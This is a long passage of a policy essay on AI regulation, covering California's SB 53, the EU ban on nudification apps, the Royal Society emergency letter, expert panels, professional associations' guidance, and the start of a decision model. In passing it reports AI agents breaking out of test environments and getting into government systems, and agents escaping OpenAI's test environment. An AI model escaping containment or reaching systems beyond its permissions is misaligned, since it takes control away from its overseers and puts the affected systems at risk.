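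SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are confidential, so state officials may know more than the public does. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the attack. On 21 August OpenAI, which had not supported the bill until Newsom signed it, asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026)).

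In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for independent organisations that check AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors. The register isn't required until January 2029, although auditors will probably be in demand well before then. A software industry group objected that California was building its own system while national and international standards were still developing.

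*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, treats the law as a first step that can supply evidence for later ones, but still calls for better incident reporting and rules for AI that automates AI research. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both positions are reasonable, but a transparency law has to cover the events that people most need to know about, and SB 53 did not reliably do so in its first year.

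### A narrow ban made quickly

The European Union banned "nudification" apps after a scandal around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Legislators added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, and it took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal. It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

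The victims could describe what had happened to them, so legislators did not need a forecast. Few people would defend the product, and a suitable bill was already before Parliament. A ban on AI in hiring would have none of these advantages, since many employers use this software lawfully and people disagree about what makes it unfair.

The ban has a narrow purpose but applies across industries. Parliament's version exempted systems with effective safeguards against making such images, which gives developers of general-purpose image models a reason to build those safeguards in. A rule about one use can therefore change a model with many other uses. But legislators can write such a rule quickly only once they know what to forbid, so this approach is poorly suited to dangers that nobody has seen yet.

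### Four cases

A sector regulator is the better choice for a diagnostic tool that looks for tumours in scans. The tool's accuracy depends on the patients, the scanner and what the doctor does with the result, and the FDA can test all of these. SB 53 would add almost nothing for a small, single-purpose program. But if the tool relies on a frontier model, the FDA would benefit from the developer's test results and advance notice of changes.

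Discrimination law applies whether a manager or a program rejects a job applicant, and the harm depends on how the employer uses the program. A frontier AI law that deals with mass deaths and billion-dollar losses doesn't address this harm. But a rule for hiring software also needs enforcement. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of some automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found only 18 published audits, partly because the law largely lets employers decide whether it covers their software. European employers will not face the AI Act's duties for hiring software until December 2027.

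Many governments have no regulator for companion chatbots. California passed a law for them, SB 243, which has applied since January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, and remind children to take breaks. This is a good use of a narrow law, because the harm comes from long conversations with vulnerable people rather than from an unusually capable model. This approach is harder when people treat a general-purpose chatbot as a friend, because the customer has chosen that use and only the developer can change how the model responds.

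When a model can find software flaws, sector regulators can and should make banks and hospitals repair their systems. But they have no authority over an attacker's model, and they usually learn about a new one when everybody else does, so someone has to test it before release. Duties on developers are most necessary in this case, yet the existing ones are weakest here. CSIS reports that the White House considered a compulsory review after Mythos, but its June 2026 order set up only a voluntary one. A federal testing centre that already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also signed them with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. SB 53 required Anthropic to explain its safeguards, but gave California no power to delay the model.

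### Are the two approaches rivals?

Most governments that regulate frontier models also regulate how AI is used. The EU's AI Act does both in one law, alongside older rules for products such as medical devices. California has SB 53 for developers and SB 243 for companion chatbots. New York put a sector regulator in charge of its frontier law. According to Alston & Bird, the state's financial regulator can now oversee large AI developers that have nothing to do with finance. The agency has experience supervising powerful companies, but it will have to hire people who understand AI.

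Model-level and sector regulation can also support each other. Model-level rules can give the FDA or a banking supervisor information they could not obtain alone, and sector regulators see problems in daily use that a laboratory test would miss. Both kinds of regulator need a legal way to share this information. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that stop officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, because federal agencies may need that information most.

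A third option is to regulate the company as a whole. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to do this, partly because some risks come from how a developer runs its business, such as how it guards against sabotage by its own staff. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already take this approach in part by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. That spares small companies, but a small company with a very capable model would also escape most of the duties.

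Conflicts arise over money, expert staff and legislators' time, and over whether a federal law should override state ones. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One would require a licence before release.

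Politicians can also use one approach as a reason to reject the other, as Newsom did in 2024. A government that plans to use both has to start earlier on the frontier regulator, because it needs new staff and new rules, even though the sector rules address harm that is easier to see today.

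## Should scientific academies declare an emergency?

On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who belong to the Royal Society asked its president, the geneticist Paul Nurse, to declare the pace of AI development an emergency. The Society has since hosted a conference on AI and mathematics, but by early December there was no sign of a public reply to the request.

### The letter to Paul Nurse

The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and what it means for humanity and civilisation. According to Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, the signers cited evidence from their own subject, mathematics, writing that in three months the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open questions at the forefront of research. They mentioned OpenAI's result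 on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and had occupied mathematicians for about 90 years.

The signers then extended their reasoning from mathematics to other fields. *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (Коваленко, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the letter, lists hacking, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation. If AI improves as fast in these fields as it has in mathematics, people cannot dismiss the warnings as exaggeration. If society waits until everyone sees the danger, it may lose the chance to respond in time.

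The mathematicians wanted the Society to publicly recognise the emergency and to use its authority to convince the government and the media. They did not propose regulations or a moratorium.

They also stated that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, explained why this mattered in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026). People often ask whether warnings about AI are company hype or an attempt by the companies to protect their interests. Green argued that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, can see the speed of development for themselves and should say so loudly.

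Green's post appeared on the blog of Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians and also a member of the Society. Tao added a note supporting the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the AI industry. Excluding people with such ties made the letter harder to dismiss, but also left out people who know the models well.

Other mathematicians could sign a companion letter, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported almost 200 signatories by the next day, and by 19 November Luckhurst put the later endorsements at 500. Support went well beyond the original group, though nobody knows how many mathematicians read the letter and decided not to sign.

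### What the Society has done since

Green and Jon Keating, both of Oxford, convened the conference on 29 October, six weeks after the letter. About 300 people filled the Society's London headquarters and more than 750 watched online, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*. Green opened by saying that mathematics might be about to enter a golden age, but that "much of what we value is under threat".

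On 16 November the Society published a note summarising the discussion. *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on the American blog Number 10, quotes the Society's description of the note. The description covers mathematical discovery, proof checking, human understanding, publishing, recognition and young researchers' prospects, but doesn't mention an emergency.

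Luckhurst doubted that a conference was the response the signers had in mind. Green helped to organise it, so calling it a brush-off would be unfair, but it dealt with how AI will affect mathematics rather than the letter's subject, which was how AI might affect everyone.

British politicians have gone further than the Society. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It identified ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of any legal power to inspect a model or stop a dangerous one. Twelve days later the prime minister made the appeal for human control of AI that the Prime Minister's Office published. There is no clear evidence that the letter influenced the committee or the prime minister. The committee cited AI agents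 that had broken out of test environments and got into government systems, which would have been sufficient reason for its conclusions without the letter.

### Independence

A warning from a mathematician with no stake in an AI company does not raise the suspicion of self-interest that the companies' own warnings do. The evidence was also easier to check than most evidence about AI, because a mathematician can read a proof, or check it with software, without trusting the company that produced it, and already knows how long people had been stuck on the problem.

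Mathematicians, however, have their own interests at stake, because AI threatens their careers and the standing of their work. Five days before the letter, 25 winners of the Fields Medal protested against the AI industry's effect on their subject (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). People whose profession is in upheaval may be quicker to see an emergency for humanity, so their claims need checking. Their account of the speed of progress agrees with the benchmark results.

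The Society as a whole would find it harder to claim independence than the 42 signers did, because its Fellows include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. *The Musk-shaped holes in the Anniversary Day Address* (Curry, 2026) quotes Nurse as saying that the Society's authority rests on its independence and the quality of its Fellowship. Curry, a biologist, replies that the Society has damaged that authority by doing so little about Musk's conduct. His complaint concerns government cuts and misinformation, but the same critics would probably raise it if the Society issued a declaration on AI. The Society could reduce the problem by applying the letter's rule and excluding anyone with ties to an AI company from the group that drafts its position.

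### Can mathematicians judge the danger?

The signers' direct evidence is about how fast AI is improving at mathematics, a subject that suits it unusually well. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can mark the answers, and mathematics is the clearest case. Being able to recognise a hard proof doesn't make someone an expert on biological weapons or on whether people could lose control of an AI system.

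The inference from mathematics to other fields is therefore stronger for some dangers than for others. Hacking resembles mathematics in that an attack on software either works or fails, and the models' hacking skills did rise sharply in 2026. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work, which is slow and hard to automate. A proof about fluid flow provides almost no evidence about whether a model would deceive its developers.

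But the signers asked the Society to act, not to take their word on weapons. Its members include biologists, computer scientists and engineers who could judge the parts of the evidence that mathematicians cannot. The objection amounts to saying that the Society should have those members examine the evidence before it decides whether to declare an emergency. That would justify taking some weeks to reply, but not failing to reply.

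### Who speaks for a divided academy?

The Royal Society has roughly 1,800 Fellows and Foreign Members, so the 42 are a little over 2% of them. Nobody has published a survey of what the others think. If Nurse declared an emergency, the Society might be speaking for many members who disagree, and the next government it advised might wonder how many Fellows supported the advice.

The Royal Society was in a similar position in 2010, when 43 Fellows complained that its public statements on climate change oversimplified the science. The Society reviewed the statements and published a new guide that September, about four months after the complaint became public. The guide separated what scientists widely agreed on from what they were still debating and what they did not understand well. It still found strong evidence that human activity had caused most of the recent warming.

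The same method would work for AI. Few informed people now dispute that capabilities in mathematics and software are rising very fast, and the Society could say so. It could add that experts disagree about how soon this will make AI dangerous in other fields, and that nobody knows how to control systems much more capable than today's. Members who reject the word "emergency" could probably accept all of that. The signers might find such a statement too cautious, but it would give ministers more useful information than the word "emergency" alone.

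### What would an emergency mean?

Some emergencies have a legal definition and legal consequences. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers facing an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare can make temporary regulations, which lapse after 30 days. The World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency if a disease meets set criteria, and can then issue recommendations to governments. Governments may still do little. After the WHO declared an emergency for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, most European countries waited until March to take strong measures.

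An academy's declaration of emergency has no legal effect and no agreed meaning. Some readers might take it as a call to halt AI development, and others as a call to spend more on cyber defence. A minister could welcome it without doing either. It is also unclear when the emergency would end.

The word "emergency" may also be less persuasive than its supporters hope. In a 2021 study, Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart showed American readers news about climate change that called the problem "climate change", a "crisis" or an "emergency". The choice of term made little difference to how readers responded.

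Supporters of declaring an emergency can cite Britain. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, in a vote with no legal force, and by the end of June the country had a legally binding target of net zero emissions by 2050. But the Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, had been working on that target for about six months, and it published its recommendation, with a date and an estimate of the cost, the day after the vote. The declaration may have hurried ministers, but they could act within weeks because the committee had already done the work.

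For AI, the parliamentary committee's ten gaps could serve as that advice. If an academy declared that the pace of AI is an emergency, and that Parliament should therefore give the government a right to inspect frontier models within a year, people could debate the claim and check whether Parliament had acted.

### Access to government

An academy can reach ministers whom most scientists cannot. In November 2025, a group of Royal Society Fellows wrote to the prime minister about a review of the English school curriculum, two days after it came out. Their *Letter to the Prime Minister* (2025), which the Society published on its website, warned that almost half of working-age adults had numeracy skills no better than those expected of children leaving primary school. The Fellows could write so quickly partly because the Society had worked on mathematics education for years and knew what it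 wanted.

That precedent weakens any claim that the Society needs months before it can speak. Its access to ministers is less valuable on AI than it was in September, though, because the prime minister now says in public much of what the signers wanted them to hear. The government still has no bill, so the Society would probably achieve more by advising on what one should contain than by repeating that the matter is urgent.

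### What other academies and panels have done

Academies usually respond to a new technology with a study. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, engineering and medicine, are best known for their consensus studies. They agree on a question with a sponsor, often a federal agency, then appoint a committee and check its members for conflicts of interest. The committee gathers evidence, agrees on findings and responds to outside reviewers' comments before the Academies publish its report. This process makes the report hard to attack, but it takes a long time.

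Kearney's *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (2026) lists two recent consensus studies on AI. Congress requested the one about AI and work through a law that took effect in January 2021. ChatGPT appeared while the study was under way, and the Academies released their report in late 2024. The committee found that AI had recently progressed rapidly but that its future course was very uncertain, and advised people to plan for a range of outcomes.

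President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for the study of AI in biology, and the committee reported about sixteen months later, in March 2025. It concluded that existing AI tools could help design simple molecules such as toxins but could not design a new virus. Six months later, researchers in California used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, with a known virus as their template. Those viruses are harmless to people, so the result didn't refute what the committee had said about pandemics. But it shows that even a careful assessment of what AI cannot do may need revising within months.

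The Academies have a faster format, the rapid expert consultation, in which a small group answers a narrow question without a full study. They used it in the first months of COVID-19. On 1 April 2020, in response to a question from officials, their experts told the White House in a letter that the virus might spread through talking and breathing. Two days later the government advised Americans to wear cloth masks. Officials had already been discussing masks, so the letter was at most one cause of the advice, but it arrived early enough that it could have influenced the decision.

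In 2026 the Academies used the format for AI and cybersecurity. The experts concluded that AI would raise the risks in the near term and could strengthen security in the long run if governments and companies invested and coordinated their work. As a statement about pace, this is more useful than a general warning because officials can learn from it that the dangerous period comes first. Kearney also quotes Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, who calls AI a transformational technology and promises further work on how to pursue it safely, but does not call it an emergency.

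### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Independent researchers write the text, experts nominated by about 30 governments and by international bodies comment on drafts, and a team at Britain's AI Security Institute runs the process. The report assesses evidence but doesn't recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can support it more easily.

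The interim version came out in May 2024, six months after the summit, and the first full report in January 2025. Work on the full report had stopped in early December. Two weeks later OpenAI announced much better test results from a new model, o3, which left the report out of date in one important respect before it was published. Bengio had to add a note about the results at the front.

Bengio's team then decided that AI was moving too fast for one report a year. They published short updates on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November, followed by a second full report in February 2026. Their findings on pace became firmer. In 2024 they wrote that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow or extremely rapid. In October 2025 they reported large gains in mathematics and programming since January, and in 2026 they found significant improvement from month to month.

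### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, set out its terms in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months later, but the diplomacy needed to set up the panel had taken almost a year and a half.

The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, as saying that AI is outpacing both scientific understanding and "governments’ ability to adapt". The panel puts the doubling time for the complexity of tasks AI can do at four to seven months, close to METR's figure. It also found that many countries cannot assess advanced AI for themselves, and that safety tools often depend on the limited test data that companies disclose. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said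 that waiting was becoming more harmful.

The panel and the *International AI Safety Report* agree on how fast AI is advancing, but they should not count as two separate confirmations, because Bengio leads both and they draw on much of the same research. The mathematicians' letter adds some support, because its signers reached a similar view from work they knew firsthand.

| Response | Time taken | Finding about pace |
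|---|---|---|
| Royal Society conference and note | 2 months from the letter | No declaration of an emergency |
| US consensus study on work | Almost 4 years from the law | Rapid recent progress, very uncertain future |
| US consensus study on biology | About 16 months from the order | Tools could design toxins but not new viruses |
| US rapid consultation on cybersecurity | Usually weeks or months for this format | Risks rise first, benefits may follow |
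| *International AI Safety Report*, interim version | 6 months from the summit | Experts disagree |
| *International AI Safety Report*, second full version | 12 months from the first | Significant improvement from month to month |
| UN panel's preliminary report | Under 5 months from appointment | AI is outpacing science and governments |

### Did governments act on any of it?

It is hard to trace a policy to any of the AI studies in the table. The biology study lost its original purpose two months before it appeared, when President Trump revoked Biden's order. Sixteen companies made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, four days after Bengio's interim report, but they must have negotiated most of the text before they could read the report. Bengio also helped lead the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's code of practice, so ideas probably passed from the report to the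 code, but nobody can separate the report's influence from his own. On the day the UN panel reported, political and technology leaders announced a new global commission on AI, which they had obviously planned beforehand.

The United States, where most frontier models come from, withheld its support from the second *International AI Safety Report* and voted against the appointment of the UN panel. Its position rests on distrust of international oversight, so more evidence about the pace of AI progress is unlikely to change it.

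One expert report on AI did lead to a law within months. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom of California asked a group of academics how the state should regulate frontier models. They published a draft in March 2025 and a final version in June, recommending transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. At the end of September, Newsom signed SB 53, which contains all three. His office said the law built on the group's work.

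The person who could sign the law had asked the academics the question, and a senator was already drafting the bill, though the academics were no more eminent than the members of the other panels and their work took about as long as the *International AI Safety Report*. The Royal Society cannot make the government ask for its advice, but it could offer the government and the parliamentary committee a short report, by a set date, on the powers Britain would need to inspect and stop a frontier model. If the Society then decided that the situation was an emergency, ministers would have proposals to act on.

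## What have professional associations done?

Most professional associations have responded to AI by telling their members how to use it at work, and have said much less about how fast companies should develop it. Unlike an academy, an association can often back its advice with rules, though these vary widely in strength.

### What an association can do

| Means | What it involves | Whom it binds |
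|---|---|---|
| Admission and discipline | Conditions for joining, and penalties for breaking a code of conduct | Members |
| Ethics opinion | An explanation of how existing rules apply to something new | Nobody directly, though disciplinary bodies may follow it |
| Publication rules | Conditions for publishing, such as disclosing the use of AI | Anyone who submits work, member or not |
| Technical standard | An agreed way to design or test a product | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
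| Public statement | A view addressed to members, governments or the public | Nobody |

The body that writes the guidance often doesn't enforce it. The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary body, and state courts license lawyers and can disbar them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, has more influence as a publisher than through its power to expel members. Since 2023 it has refused to accept AI systems as authors, and researchers who want to publish in its journals have to comply.

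### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people from ten countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss the automation of mathematics. A group of 16 then spent eight months drafting a text and consulting other mathematicians. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told *Scientific American* that it was "a long, arduous process". The group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026 (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026).

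They argued that AI threatens the way mathematicians check, credit and choose their work. Models produce proofs that look right but may not be, and often fail to cite the people whose ideas they use. Companies announce results in press releases before anyone else can assess them. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to take full responsibility for what they publish. It also has recommendations for others:

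- Professional bodies should write policies on AI in publishing and reviewing, prepare sample licences that protect authors' work from use as training data without consent, and help members get legal advice when they deal with AI companies. They should also prepare to get involved if someone claims a major result by unconventional means.
- Policymakers should regulate the AI industry, strengthen authors' legal rights and pay for public computing infrastructure. They should consult experts instead of relying on press releases, because companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate.

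The advice to prepare for a major result was good, since OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem three months later. The warning about exaggeration looks less justified in hindsight, because many mathematicians were soon surprised by how much the models could do.

The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the field's worldwide body, endorsed the declaration. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reports that the IMU's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, wrote that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. The London Mathematical Society's notice *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published the same day, summarised the text without taking a side. On 5 August the European Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026)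 announced that the society would not endorse it. The executive committee said that mathematicians held a wide range of views and that the opportunities AI might create needed more attention in the discussion.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published their own declaration. They signed as individuals, so no committee had to approve the text. Tao (2026) explained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions, and regretted that there had been no time to consult people as the Leiden group had.

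The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a means to understanding. When a person solves a famous problem, other mathematicians spend years simplifying the proof, connecting it to earlier work and teaching it to students. If companies mass-produce answers, nobody may do that work, and students may lose the problems they would have learned from. The medallists called for urgent action by mathematicians, AI companies and society, but proposed no particular rule. By 22 September, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration, according to Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026).

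At least one association was faster. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) appeared on 10 September, a day before the declaration. Four of the society's current and incoming officers signed it. They worried that outsiders had no access to OpenAI's model, but joined in "admiration and celebration of this achievement". An association's leaders can evidently comment within two days, though they take much longer to agree on demands that thousands of members will accept.

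Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objected to ranking understanding above problem-solving. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand a subject, while others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. He did not want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament was wrong. OpenAI had given him early access to some models but had never paid him.

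In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejected more of the argument. Nguyen pointed out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no single person can take in. A machine-made proof that a computer has checked would extend the same practice. Finding longitude at sea was once a prized skill, and few people regret that satellites now do it. Nguyen's employer competes in the race the medallists criticised, but the point about long human proofs is sound. It answers the worry about relying on results that nobody fully understands, though it doesn't explain how students will learn to judge which results are worth understanding.

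### What happened when mathematicians advised the companies

OpenAI responded to the medallists by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with nine unpaid members including Gowers and Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. When the group was announced on 21 September, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The company wanted advice on how to release the results.

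AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), eight days after the announcement. It first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. It said companies that did so anyway should release significant results as soon as possible, search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, and write up each proof as a normal paper. They should also report how many comparable problems the model had failed to solve, and help pay for the work of understanding the results.

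On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers at once. The Association for Human Mathematics' *Statements* (2026) accused the company of ignoring the group's central request. That accusation is fair about testing, but the group had also asked for prompt release. Calegari's *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026) found tremendous ideas in papers that were "atrociously written" and broke the profession's norms on attribution. Two weeks later the Société Mathématique de France's *Communiqué Sur l'avenir de la recherche mathématique* (2026) complained that the release disregarded every standard of authorship, citation and exposition.

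Hairer had acknowledged from the start that the companies could ignore the group. Calegari concluded that mathematicians should focus on what they control, namely hiring, publishing and training. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, had already criticised the medallists for overlooking this. Doğan wrote, in the same Proofs and Prompts article as Nguyen, that universities had for decades rewarded people for producing papers, so it was strange to blame machines for becoming very good at it. A meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard on 22 and 23 October took up the same problem. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends changing what universities reward, and suggests steps on hiring and review that departments could take immediately.

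### Law, medicine and psychology

On 29 July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics opinion on generative AI. The opinion explained that, under their existing duties, lawyers must understand the limits of an AI tool and check its output as far as the task requires. They also need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter.

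Courts were already penalizing lawyers for misusing AI before the opinion came out. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, under a rule that long predated AI. Bar authorities in several states, including Texas and Oregon, have since issued their own opinions. Penalties have become heavier. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations and referred them to the state bar. Even so, by late 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court cases around the world involving material that AI had made up. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, whom no bar association can discipline.

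The American Medical Association has had a policy on AI since 2018, and it published principles covering generative AI in November 2023. In June 2025 it called for AI tools used in patient care to be explainable, as judged by an independent body rather than the developer. These policies guide the association's lobbying but do not bind doctors, whose licences come from state boards.

In February 2025 the American Psychological Association warned the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that pose as therapists. It published guidance for practitioners that June, and in November it advised the public not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps in place of professional care.

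| Association | Guidance | Months after ChatGPT | Share of the profession using AI, by the association's own survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | Principles, November 2023 | 12 | 38% in 2023 |
| American Bar Association | Ethics opinion, July 2024 | 20 | 11% in 2023, 30% in 2024 |
| American Psychological Association | Practice guidance, June 2025 | 31 | 29% in 2024, 56% in 2025 |

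The surveys asked different questions, so they can't show which profession was furthest behind. But in each survey, a substantial minority was already using AI before the guidance came out. The delay probably did limited harm where an existing duty clearly applied, as with invented citations. It mattered more where members had to guess, for instance about what a client must agree to.

### Computing societies

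Computing societies are in a different position, because some of their members build advanced AI. Since 2018, ACM's code of ethics has required extraordinary care with machine-learning systems. It also says that people should frequently reassess a system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict, or else not deploy it. Frontier models fit that description well. But the code can do little to stop a company from releasing a model. The passage is also about deployment, so it would not clearly have covered the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment.

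ACM's American policy committee published principles for generative AI in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. The committee said that the law should limit the technology where necessary to reduce harm, and that no high-risk system should operate without adequate safeguards, including human involvement. IEEE, the engineers' association, has concentrated on standards. Its voluntary standard 7000, published in 2021, sets out how engineers can consider ethical concerns when they design a system. Such standards usually take years to agree on.

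The societies have been cautious or divided on the pace of AI itself. In April 2023, two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a letter acknowledging the risks and asking for more research and cooperation. Like the medallists, they signed as individuals. In July the British Computer Society organised a letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, that called AI a force for good and not an existential threat.

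AAAI's 2025 report on the future of AI research included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 70% opposed halting research on human-level AI until it could be fully controlled, so AAAI could hardly have demanded a halt on the field's behalf. However, the survey predates the events of 2026, and a new one would be more useful to governments than another statement of principles.

### Is society-wide risk their business?

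Some associations' rules seem to limit them to their members' concerns. According to the American Mathematical Society's *Policy Statements and Guidelines*, its Council may speak on matters affecting the status of mathematics or mathematicians. The Council has read this broadly, adopting a statement on Russia's invasion of Ukraine eleven days after it began and speaking on the drawing of voting districts. So the bylaws would probably not stop it from commenting on the pace of AI. The society has set up an Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community, whose remit is AI's effects on research, publishing, education and mathematicians themselves.

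The Leiden Declaration calls for regulation because of warfare, mass surveillance and threats to democracy, but most of it concerns research. Mathematicians who wanted a warning about the danger to humanity as a whole wrote to the Royal Society instead. Others formed a new body, the Association for Human Mathematics (2026), in September. Membership is free and open to anyone, but members publicly promise not to work for AI companies and not to publish text written by AI. In November, after Anthropic announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) called for urgent democratic oversight of AI companies and described their uncontrolled growth as a threat to society. An association can make such statements without dividing its members if they joined for that purpose. Doctors founded a similar association, International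 Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, in 1980.

An older association with a mixed membership has good reasons to be more careful. People join to get journals, conferences or insurance, and they may resent paying for opinions they reject. Its advice carries less weight outside its members' expertise, but within that expertise it can still help with risks that affect everyone. In *AI is Statistics* (March 2026), the Royal Statistical Society made nine recommendations, mostly to government, regulators and funders. One is that regulators adopt a common statistical framework for evaluating AI, so that companies report how uncertain their results are and how they differ between groups of people. The society also warned that a single check before release is not enough for a model that changes afterwards. It compared the current need to that of the early 1990s, when medical research outgrew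 the methods for judging treatments and Britain created a national programme to assess treatments.

Associations of lawyers and doctors are mostly right to focus on their members' own work. Bar associations, for example, are best placed to say what a lawyer owes a client who never agreed to the use of AI. That focus is harder to defend in computing, because ACM's code makes the public good the primary consideration, and for members who train frontier models, society-wide risk is part of the job. Computing societies should at least be able to tell an engineer what to do when an employer plans to release a model that the engineer believes is unsafe.

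### Protecting incomes and status

Professions have often used safety as a reason to keep out competitors, and AI is a new competitor. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy and reserved that work for licensed professionals, with support from the state's association of social workers. The safety concern is real, because chatbots have given dangerous advice to vulnerable people. But a ban also protects therapists' fees, and some of the people it affects cannot afford a therapist.

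In mathematics the charge is more about status than money. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, shares most of the declaration's values but finds that its recommendations focus more on preserving the culture of mathematics. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) draws a comparison with librarians, who once feared that online search would end the chance discoveries people made while browsing the shelves. It largely did, and people found other ways to work. The comparison is weaker for training, because a student who never struggles with a problem may not learn to do mathematics, while a reader who stops browsing can still read.

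Some of the rules cost members money. Under the ABA's opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes getting AI to draft a document may charge for those 15 minutes and the time spent checking the draft, but not for the hours the work used to take. The Association for Human Mathematics asks its members to turn down some of the best-paid jobs open to mathematicians, although this costs nothing to members who would never have been offered one. An association's advice deserves more trust when it restricts the association's own members. Advice that mainly restricts their competitors deserves closer scrutiny, and governments can ask for evidence that the restriction helps clients or patients, as they would with a proposal from an AI company.

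## What do formal models say about when to act?

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of when people should hold back a technology that might be dangerous. Their answers range from launching superintelligence almost immediately to spreading a new technology over nearly sixty years. Because most of the inputs are assumptions, none of the models can supply a date, but they can show which assumptions change the answer and by how much.

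### A two-step example

Suppose a danger from AI is real with probability p. A government can act now, at cost c, and prevent harm H, or it can wait and learn whether the danger is real. If it is not, the government saves c. If it is, there is a probability q that the harm strikes before the government can respond. Otherwise the government responds in time, again at cost c.

Acting now costs c for certain. Waiting costs H with probability pq, and c with probability p(1 − q). Acting now is therefore better when

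c < pqH + p(1 − q)c

Moving the terms with c to the left and dividing by H gives

c/H < pq / (1 − p(1 − q))

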